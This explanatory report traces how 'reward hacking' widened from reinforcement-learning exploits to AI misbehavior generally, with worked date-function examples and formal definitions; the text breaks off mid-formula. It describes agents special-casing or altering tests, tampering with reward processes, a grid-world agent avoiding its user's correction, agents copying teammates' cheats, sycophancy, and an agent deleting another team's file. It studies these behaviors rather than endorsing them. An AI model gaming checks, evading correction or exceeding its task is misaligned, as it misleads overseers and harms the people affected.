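# How the meaning of "reward hacking" widened, from exploits in reinforcement learning to AI misbehavior in general

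## Rewards, scores and what it means to optimize one

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, "reward hacking" originally meant scoring highly on the objective a system's designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error and a number, the reward, records how well each attempt went. By 2026 researchers, companies and journalists were using the term far more widely, often for behavior in which it is hard to identify any reward.

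In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program plays a boat-racing game by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints that users of AI agents posted publicly. Of these, 328 concern sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, illustrates "reward hacking" with an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a file another team was still using. The collection of complaints shows how loosely the term is now used. Its automatic classifier labeled only 217 of the reports, about 6 percent, as "reward hacking", although all of them appear under the name Reward Hacking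 in the Wild.

The boat's points were its reward in training. A chatbot may have learned to flatter because people rated flattering answers higher, or it may have picked up the habit elsewhere. It is unclear what reward or score, if any, deleting the file raised. Whether the three cases belong in the same category depends on how each system came to act as it did, and a few ideas from reinforcement learning are enough to explain what we would need to know to decide.

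### Learning from a number

A reinforcement learning system acts according to a policy, which sets how likely each action is in each situation. In a video game, the actions are controller inputs. A language model's actions are pieces of text, some of which may be commands that a computer runs. Its policy consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After one action or a long series of them, separate software computes the reward signal, the number that the training process uses to make some behavior more likely and other behavior less likely.

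In supervised learning, people supply examples with correct labels and the system learns to match them. A reinforcement learning system isn't given the right answers, so it has to try actions, and the reward can only strengthen the ones it has tried. Designers like reinforcement learning because it can find solutions they would never have thought of. For the same reason, they cannot list in advance all the ways the system might earn the reward.

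Most of what people want from a program is hard to measure, so designers reward a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives three that matter for current models: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler one. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without the harder task of lifting the block and placing it on the blue one.

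Height was a sensible proxy as long as people pictured only arms that lift blocks. Proxies commonly have this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy tracks the goal in the cases people had in mind when they chose it, but optimization searches beyond those cases and keeps whatever makes the proxy high, including behavior that makes it high for the wrong reason.

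Goodhart's law applies only under optimization pressure, since a measure that nobody acts on stays as informative as it was. This report therefore distinguishes a score that merely exists from an optimized reward signal, which is a score that training, or selection among outputs, has actually pushed the system to increase.

Specification gaming, a broader term, doesn't require that condition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. No algorithm trained the student on a reward signal. Much of what people now call reward hacking fits this definition better than the narrow one.

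### One piece of code in three settings

During training, the developer's software changes a language model's weights. In an evaluation, the developer or an outside group runs the model on set tasks and records the results without changing its weights. In deployment, people use the model for their own purposes, usually without scoring anything.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, has to write a function that converts dates from one format to another. The task comes with ten example inputs and their expected outputs. The agent can try to solve the general problem, in which case its function gets seven of the ten right and fails on three awkward ones. It can also special-case the examples by writing code that recognizes the ten inputs and returns the expected outputs. That version gets all ten right but can't convert any other date.

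In training, let the reward be the number of tests passed, and let the agent try each approach equally often. The average reward is then 8.5. A common type of algorithm compares every attempt with the average:

- special-casing: 10 − 8.5 = +1.5
- honest attempt: 7 − 8.5 = −1.5

A positive difference makes the behavior more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. In a toy policy with only these two options, a textbook update rule with a step size of 0.1 raises the chance of special-casing from 50 to about 54 percent after one special-cased attempt. One honest attempt has the same effect, because the update makes honest attempts less likely and special-casing is the only alternative. Training runs repeat such steps many times.

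Language models often learn through a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) describes the algorithm, which samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. In the date example the standard deviation is 1.5, so +1.5 and −1.5 become +1 and −1, and the direction of each push stays the same.

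The honest attempt falls below the average here only because the other attempt scored higher. If the other attempt had been a careless program that passed three tests, the average would have been 5 and the honest attempt would have earned +2. The agent could not learn to special-case from this reward if it never happened to try it. Once it special-cases every time, every attempt scores 10 and so does the average, so all the differences are zero. The reward then stops reinforcing special-casing, but nothing discourages it either.

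Real training has the same weakness. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen language models, explains that rewards for software tasks usually come from running tests on the finished code. These tests cannot establish how the agent got the code to pass, so it may receive the reward after looking up the original fix, altering the tests, or fitting its code to the tests it can see.

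If an outside evaluator then gives the finished model the same task and the agent writes the same special-cased function, the evaluator records ten out of ten. The model's weights are unchanged, but the measurement is less valid. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out that an evaluation full of unintended solutions may not measure what its makers think, and that it penalizes models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. In NIST's view, the validity of the result depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies this idea by planting weaknesses in its tasks, so that software can flag every use of one without guessing at motives. In such a benchmark, a "reward hack" is the use of a planted weakness, even if it never raised a training reward.

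In the third setting, a user pastes the ten examples into a request and asks for a function that converts dates. The agent returns the same special-cased code, and the user discovers the problem when the first real date comes in. The user keeps no score that the agent could raise, and no update follows.

These settings are not strictly separate, for two reasons. First, selecting by score can favor some behaviors even when no weights are updated. If a developer has the agent write twenty programs and keeps the one that passes the most tests, the special-cased program wins. A company that picks between two candidate models by their benchmark results is also selecting by score. Second, conversations from deployment can end up in the training data for a later model. Whether a score was optimized therefore depends on how people used it, wherever it came from.

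The other complication is that a model's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models, and uses "reward hacking" to mean cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too. When agents then worked on a new problem without seeing teammates' work, the cheating rate was 70 percent among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen an empty record. The models had already been trained and the groups differed in what the agents had read, so the cheating could spread without a reward signal reinforcing it. Earlier training may still have made the models ready to cheat in this way, but the experiments were not designed to test that.

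### Four questions

The date function suggests what to ask whenever someone calls a piece of behavior reward hacking.

1. Was there a reward or a score?
2. Did training, or selection among outputs, optimize it?
3. Did the unwanted act score higher than the wanted one?
4. Was the model aiming at the score?

For identical code, the answers come out like this:

| | In training | Before an outside evaluator | For a user who keeps no score |
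|---|---|---|---|
| A reward or score? | Yes, tests passed | Yes, tests passed | No |
| Optimized? | Yes | No, unless someone selects by it | No |
| Unwanted act higher? | Yes, 10 against 7 | Yes, 10 against 7 | Does not arise |
| Model aiming at it? | Cannot tell from the code | Cannot tell from the code | Cannot tell from the code |

The table covers only what happens in each setting. An agent that writes special-case code for a user may well have learned to do so in training, on other tasks that rewarded passing tests. It may instead have picked up the habit from human-written code, or misread the request. Answering the second question for a deployed model requires knowledge of its training, which outsiders seldom have.

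For the first question, the relevant score would be one that the agent's work received or might have received. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public record of safety tests from which Faisal took the deleted file, reports a different score, which is how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating makes that score worse, so an attempt to improve it could not explain the cheating.

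A score can also meet the first three conditions outside reinforcement learning. One case that Rogero counts as reward hacking involves image classifiers that learned, through supervised training, to spot pneumonia in chest scans. They did this partly by recognizing scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Training optimized a score, and the shortcut raised it. In this respect the classifiers are more like the boat than a deployed chatbot with no score is, even though they were trained with labels and no reward. But it would be odd to say that an image classifier aims at its score.

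The fourth question is the hardest, partly because of how people talk about the subject. Engineers often say that a reinforcement learning agent "tries to maximize reward". This is a fair description of the algorithm, which changes the policy in whatever direction raises reward, but the resulting policy need not contain any idea of reward. Similarly, evolution favored animals that sought out sugar because well-fed animals left more offspring, but a bear raids a beehive to get honey, not to have more offspring.

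*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent could meet this standard without explicitly representing reward. An agent writing the special-cased date function does not face that choice. It might write the same ten lines of code out of a habit that training reinforced, because it believes the ten examples are all the user cares about, or because it expects a grader to count passes.

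Vaid's experiments suggest a way to begin separating such explanations. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" and others saw it labeled "rejected", with nothing else changed. Nearly every agent shown the accepted cheat copied it, so the prospect of passing seems to have mattered. But most of those shown the rejected cheat copied it too, which would be strange if they were only trying to pass the check, so imitation probably explains part of the behavior.

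An agent can also aim at a reward that doesn't exist. If it works for a user who keeps no score, it may still special-case because it wrongly expects a hidden grader. In that setting, the answer to the first two questions is "no" and the answer to the fourth is "yes". The boat earned points and was trained, so the answer to the first three is "yes", but its circling doesn't show that it was aiming at the score.

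## 2016 to 2024: Exploiting a flawed reward, from first examples to formal definitions

Most later definitions of reward hacking refer back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behavior that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. The six researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought that talk of superintelligence had made the subject needlessly speculative. They described five problems, including reward hacking, that people could study with existing systems.

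"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts AI safety problems by where a design goes wrong. Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often is impractical. Sometimes the objective is right, but the system learns from poor data or explores in dangerous ways. In reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective function, the formula that the system maximizes. More data and better learning do not help in that case, because even a perfect learner would maximize the wrong formula.

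### An objective with an easy way out

Amodei and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when an objective has a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes it but defeats the designer's purpose. Their first example is a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites the memory next to it. If the code that computes the reward contains such an error, an agent may stumble on a way to trigger it and receive an enormous reward. They point out that, because nothing in training marks the overflow as a bug, it is simply part of how the environment works for the agent, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other.

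Their other main example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Its designer could choose between two rewards that both sound reasonable, but each has a loophole. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes.

The 2016 account reached beyond reinforcement learning. One of its cases comes from genetic algorithms, which score a population of candidate designs, keep the best and vary them to produce the next generation. Researchers used one to evolve a circuit that would keep time, but it produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. No agent received rewards while it acted, but selecting designs by their scores was enough for one to succeed in an unintended way.

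Amodei and colleagues traced the problem to six sources:

- Partially observed goals. The task is to get the office clean, but the robot knows the office only through its camera, so the designer rewards what the camera shows. A robot with its eyes closed sees no mess.
- Complicated systems. The more complex a program is, the more bugs it is likely to contain, and some of them will affect the reward. In some versions of *Super Mario*, certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code.
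- Abstract rewards. To reward something like tidiness, a designer may have to rely on a neural network that has learned to recognize it, and neural networks can give badly wrong answers to unusual inputs.
- Goodhart's law. Under ordinary conditions, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach. If the designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops. An advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still. A short burst of clicks can then give one ad a permanent lead, and clicks no longer show which ads are useful.
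- Environmental embedding. Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it, for instance with the sensor that counts the score in a board game. If a person hands out the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person.

When the robot pours away bleach, the reward process works as its designer built it, and the fault is in the formula. The formula may be fine when an agent tampers with the score sensor. Amodei and colleagues grouped these different problems to answer the objection that each case merely reflects one designer's incompetence, and that the remedy is to choose a better objective next time. If the same few causes keep producing bad objectives, researchers can work on those causes.

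None of the remedies they suggested covers all six. For example, a cap on the maximum reward would limit the damage from a buffer overflow but would not stop a robot from closing its eyes. They also suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant and then monitor. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) later built a benchmark on much the same idea.

The definition concerns the objective and the designer's intent, and it leaves open whether the agent is trying to get reward. The surrounding discussion is less precise, and at one point Amodei and colleagues describe a learning system as an adversary that "would like to find any way it can" to exploit its reward function. Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target, later read the 2016 definition as conflating two separate behaviors.

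### The vase

Amodei and colleagues listed "negative side effects" as a separate problem from reward hacking, although both come from a wrong objective. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase, because nothing else in the room affects the reward.

The robot that knocks over a vase still does its job and causes the damage incidentally, while the robot that closes its eyes does not clean at all. The two problems can overlap, since knocking over a vase may save time and so raise the reward, but they call for different solutions. Amodei and colleagues considered limiting side effects by penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings more than it needs to. For reward hacking, they looked for ways to make the reward itself harder to exploit.

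By these categories, the agent that freed up shared storage by deleting another team's file resembles the robot with the vase. It completed its task but destroyed something that the task description didn't mention. Calling this reward hacking applies the term to something that the 2016 paper put in a different category.

### The boat

In December 2016, OpenAI described an agent that circled a lagoon in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* instead of finishing the race. The game gives points for hitting targets but does not directly reward progress around the course. The lagoon held three targets that reappear after being knocked over, and the agent timed its turns to hit them each time they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players.

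According to OpenAI, circling earned the boat a higher score than was possible by completing the course in the normal way. Circling was therefore the better strategy under the reward OpenAI used, not a mistake that more training would have corrected.

Whether the boat's behavior counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. OpenAI had added the game to an internal benchmark for learning algorithms, assuming that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Someone who only wanted to know whether an algorithm could raise a score would have called the result a success. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about specification gaming in general. They compare it with Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Flipping a Lego block and playing Move 37 were both unexpected solutions,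 and Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate desirable solutions from undesirable ones. They also warn that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, so the same faulty reward can do more harm as algorithms improve.

More than eight years later, Laidlaw (2025) still used the boat example to open *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk that presented a formal definition. Laidlaw said that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it, but that it is hard to define.

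### Gaming and tampering

By 2018 there were several lists of such cases. That April, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined them into a public list of about 30 examples and used the name "specification gaming". The list had around 60 examples by 2020. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because the simulator's physics allowed it. The name leaves out the word "reward", which suits a list that also includes designs produced by evolutionary algorithms.

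Other researchers kept "reward hacking" as the general term and divided it into types. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defines it as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. The paper calls this "reward gaming" if the loophole is in what the reward function rewards, and "reward tampering" if the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Designers can in principle prevent gaming by improving the reward function, although the paper calls it one of the biggest open questions whether they can do so in practice. Improving the reward function does not prevent tampering, because the agent can bypass it.

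In 2019, *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* described the mechanisms more precisely. Let U* be what the designer wants and U the proxy.

In specification gaming, U and U* are correlated under normal circumstances, but U is highest outside those circumstances. The boat scores higher by following the racetrack than by driving in similar ways, but it scores highest by circling in the lagoon. In a side effect, U stays the same while U* changes. The proxy has the same value whether the vase is broken or whole, so maximizing it may lead to either. Tampering has a different causal structure, in which U normally depends on U* but also on something else, such as a stored setting or the feedback that people give. The agent changes that other thing, which raises U without changing U*.

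*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, made tampering a subject of its own. The paper, a revision of work first posted in 2019, defines tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on the reward process, and explicitly excludes the gaming of a reward function. An agent can tamper with the function itself, for example by rewriting its code or corrupting the feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

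They illustrate the incentive with a small grid world containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two stored settings, one for each type of object, fix its reward at +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular square. The settings wrongly favor rocks at the start, but the user corrects them if the agent visits the square where the user stands. An optimal standard agent will set both to +1 and collect everything, since each rock then earns it a point instead of losing it one.

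Everitt and colleagues then change how the agent plans. If it judges every plan by its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its later behavior, it does best by avoiding the user and continuing to gather rocks. This counts as tampering even though the agent never rewrites its reward function, because the designer was relying on it to pass the user. If the agent instead plans as though its present reward function would also govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

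The agent's behavior alone therefore doesn't determine whether something counts as tampering. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward process and which conditions the designer took for granted. This is often easy with a coding agent. If the reward is the number of tests passed, special-casing the ten date examples exploits the tests as they are, while deleting a failing test changes the process that computes the reward. Later experiments gave language models opportunities to tamper in this way.

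In other cases the boundary is harder to draw. The robot that closes its eyes changes the input to its reward function but not the function itself. Everitt and colleagues would presumably call this input tampering, yet they also describe input tampering as a variety of gaming, which their general definition excludes. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead treated tampering as one of the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming. They imagine a system that routes traffic according to users' wishes. It could raise its reward by giving people good directions, or by nudging them toward destinations that are easier to reach, which would change the wishes that define the task.

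By the early 2020s, a term that one researcher used for the general problem could be another's name for a special case. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues tried to define reward hacking mathematically. They treated tampering as a special case of it and called the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise". The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, although its abstract still defined "reward hacking".

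### When two rewards can pull apart

Skalse and colleagues asked when optimizing a proxy could make behavior worse. Because reinforcement learning is hard to predict and can jump suddenly to a new kind of behavior, they assumed very little about the training process and considered only which policies are available and how two reward functions rank them.

Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the other. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

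J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*.

The date function from the previous section makes a small example. Let the proxy be the share of the ten tests that the code passes, and let the true value stand for how useful the code is to someone with real dates to convert. Suppose that only three policies are available:

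| Policy | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Special-casing | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Idle (writes nothing) | 0 | 0 |

Moving from idle to an honest attempt raises both the proxy and the true value. Moving from idle to special-casing also raises both, since a function that converts ten dates is slightly better than none. But moving from an honest attempt to special-casing raises the proxy by 0.3 and lowers the true value by 0.6, so the pair is hackable.

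If the designer removes special-casing from the set, say by generating fresh test dates each time so that the agent has no fixed list to recognize, only the honest attempt and idling remain. The honest attempt scores higher in both columns, so the same two reward functions are now unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on both the rewards and the possible behaviors, and a designer can remove it by taking away an option, without changing the reward formula.

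A proxy can easily be hackable even if it is just a simpler version of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show this with another cleaning robot, which can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards the robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair of proxy and true reward is unhackable. If the owner rewards it for the attic alone, a clean attic scores higher under the proxy than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

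A proxy can also be hackable because it ignores differences in value. Suppose the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, and the owner gives the robot a reward of 1 for each. This pair of rewards is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair becomes hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic and the bedroom, worth 2.5 together, than the kitchen alone. The details the owner leaves out must not add up to more than any detail the proxy includes.

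These examples allow only a few fixed policies. The main theorem in the paper concerns policies that can also act at random, with any mixture of probabilities. If the set of policies includes all of these, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable in only two ways: they rank all policies identically, or one of them is constant and ranks nothing. (The abstract mentions only the constant case.)

A change to the example shows why mixing policies matters. Suppose we replace special-casing with a program that passes all ten tests and also handles most other dates, with a proxy value of 1.0 and a true value of 0.8. The proxy and the true value now both rank idling lowest, the honest attempt second and the new program highest, so the pair is unhackable on these three policies. But if the agent writes the new program three times out of four and does nothing the fourth time, its average proxy value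 is 0.75 and its average true value is 0.6. The honest attempt scores 0.7 on both. Moving from the honest attempt to the mixture therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true value, which makes the pair hackable once mixtures are allowed.

The proof generalizes this. A policy's value is the sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions rank policies differently, some shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Agents that can adjust their probabilities freely can always make a small shift of this kind. The theorem still holds for policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, and for policies that are only slightly random. A finite list of policies may not allow such a shift, and for that case Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite result. Every reward function has an unhackable partner that is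 neither constant nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies on the list behave differently.

The theorem about mixtures is more relevant to language models because they assign probabilities to possible outputs. Under that theorem, almost any practical proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat a learned reward as a specification to optimize without limit. They recommend using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

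This is weaker than it may sound. The definition counts a reversal of any size, so a tiny fall in true value is enough. It is also symmetric, so two functions are hackable even if they disagree only about some elaborate behavior with a low proxy score and a high true value, which optimizing the proxy would be unlikely to produce. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that only experiments can show how often hacking happens. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Sometimes the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept climbing.

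### Worse than the starting point

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that would identify when reward hacking has happened. They saw that it had to specify both what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad the result must be. A system trained on the exact negative of the true reward would perform terribly, but hardly anyone would call this reward hacking, because the reward was never a plausible stand-in for the goal. The definition also needs a threshold for bad results because optimizing a proxy rarely produces the best possible behavior, and a mediocre result is not a hack.

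They answer both with a reference policy, which their 2024 text calls the "base policy". It represents the behavior that made the proxy look sensible. Laidlaw explained in the 2025 talk that this may be what a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that supplied the data for learning it. Their definition has two parts:

1. Among the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy, the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation.
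2. A policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

When both conditions hold, the optimized policy is reward hacking. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true goal is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, which serves as the reference. But the optimized cars learned to block the on-ramps, which raised average speed by keeping the highway clear while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this problem could not be predicted from the correlation under human driving.

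The choice of reference policy matters a great deal, as the date function shows. Suppose that training on tests passed has produced an agent that always special-cases, with a true value of 0.1. Whether it is reward hacking depends on what we compare it with:

| Reference policy | Correlation of proxy and true value | True value of the reference | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% honest, 10% idle | 1 | 0.63 | Yes, 0.1 is lower |
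| 10% honest, 90% idle | 1 | 0.07 | No, 0.1 is higher |
| 60% honest, 30% special-casing, 10% idle | 0 | 0.45 | No, the proxy does not qualify |

The agent writes the same code in every row. It is reward hacking compared with mostly honest programmers, but the definition does not apply when the comparison is with programmers who hardly ever write anything, because the agent is a small improvement on them. In the last row, the reference policy already special-cases so often that passing tests no longer correlates with writing useful code. The definition therefore does not apply there either, even though training made the agent much worse, from 0.45 to 0.1.

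This is partly reasonable, since a developer who trains on a measure that has visibly stopped working has made a different mistake from one whose sensible measure failed under optimization pressure. But many people would say the agent in the second row is cheating too, and the definition has no term for cheating that leaves the user slightly better off than before.

The same choice arises with the boat. Its behavior is reward hacking when compared with that of human players who finish the race, but not necessarily when compared with that of an untrained agent that steers at random and never finishes. If finishing is all that counts, the boat does no worse than the untrained agent, so its behavior is not reward hacking by that comparison.

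Laidlaw and colleagues criticized the earlier definition as too restrictive, since the only proxies it clears are the true reward in another form. Their own definition allows a proxy to be wildly wrong in situations that the reference policy seldom or never reaches. This also points to a remedy, which is to optimize the proxy while keeping the policy close to the reference. They prove that

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

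The gains are improvements over the reference policy. The two σ's measure how much each reward varies under that policy, and r is the correlation between them. The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the situations and actions common under the reference policy. If the part in brackets is positive, the true reward has gone up, even though nobody can measure it directly. A weaker correlation or a larger departure makes a positive value harder to get.

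The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. The reference policy in the table's first row mixes honest attempts with idling and never special-cases, so the inequality guarantees nothing about an agent that special-cases, even if the correlation is perfect.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments, including traffic. In a simulated pandemic, a program set lockdown rules using a proxy that left out the political cost of its decisions. Another program gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A chatbot learned from a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer. In a simple grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes earned extra proxy reward for standing in a spot from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. The table gives the median true reward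 over five training runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Reference policy | Optimized for the proxy alone | Proxy plus the best penalty for departing from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

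In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and optimizing the proxy alone brought the true reward below the reference. The definition therefore captures these cases. But they were already recognizable as reward hacking, and three came from an earlier study of it, so the experiment is a weaker test of whether the definition excludes cases that aren't reward hacking.

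Another limitation is that the "true" reward in the chatbot row is itself a proxy. Nobody has a formula for a truly good answer, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger and more robust reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train the chatbot directly on the larger model because they found that, with enough optimization, it could be hacked too.

### Before the term applies

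These accounts require different information before anyone can say that a piece of behavior qualifies:

| Account | What someone has to specify | Must a system have optimized the score? | What makes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues | An objective and the designer's intent | Yes, by implication | An easy solution maximizes the objective and defeats the intent |
| Specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues | A literal objective and the intended outcome | No | The behavior meets the objective without the outcome |
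| Reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues | The reward process and the conditions its designer relies on | No | The agent influences the process by breaking those conditions |
| Hackable rewards, Skalse and colleagues | Two reward functions, an environment and a set of policies | No | Some change of policy raises one and lowers the other |
| Reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues | A proxy, a true reward and a reference policy | Yes | The proxy was reasonable, and optimizing it left the true reward below the reference |

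None of these definitions requires the agent to aim at the reward. An evolved circuit can qualify under the 2016 account, and the formal definitions refer only to policies and their values. Evidence about what a model was thinking could not settle whether any of the definitions applies, except perhaps where it concerns tampering that a designer would otherwise miss.

If we take the ten examples as the literal request, we can call the agent's special-cased function specification gaming without knowing anything more, even though the user keeps no score. We can also call tests passed and real usefulness a hackable pair, but this only describes two ways of ranking programs and doesn't explain why the agent wrote this one. To call it reward hacking in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues, we would need to know that training had optimized the agent for passing tests, and how useful its code was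 before that training.

The formal definitions could apply to the deleted file if training had rewarded the agent for freeing storage space and the true reward included the harm to the other team. Without such training, the deletion is more like the broken vase.

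## 2022 to 2025: Sycophancy and other habits learned from human approval

A program can compute the score in a racing game, but not the quality of a piece of advice. Chatbot developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), produced new examples of "reward hacking", including flattery, padding and needless refusals. Some of these habits come from mistakes in the reward model, and others from human preferences themselves, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one.

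### How approval becomes a number

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe the usual procedure in three stages. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and fine-tune it on example answers. This stage is supervised learning and involves no reward. Next, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give every answer a score, r, that accounts for these choices. The usual formula is

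P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that each is equally likely to be preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the last stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty that limits how far the chatbot changes during this stage.

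People judge only a sample of answers, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores any others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of how this can go wrong. If longer answers were always better among those people compared, the reward model may learn to score length itself. The chatbot then gets higher scores by writing longer answers, even when they are longer than any that people compared and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

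### Choosing from many answers

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true quality of a chatbot's answers changes as the chatbot is optimized for a higher score. Paying people to judge answers at every step would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a chatbot against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

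One of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, involves no further training. The chatbot writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the picked answers differ, as a distribution, from the chatbot's ordinary ones. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

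If d is the square root of this divergence, true quality relative to the starting point follows

R = d(a − bd).

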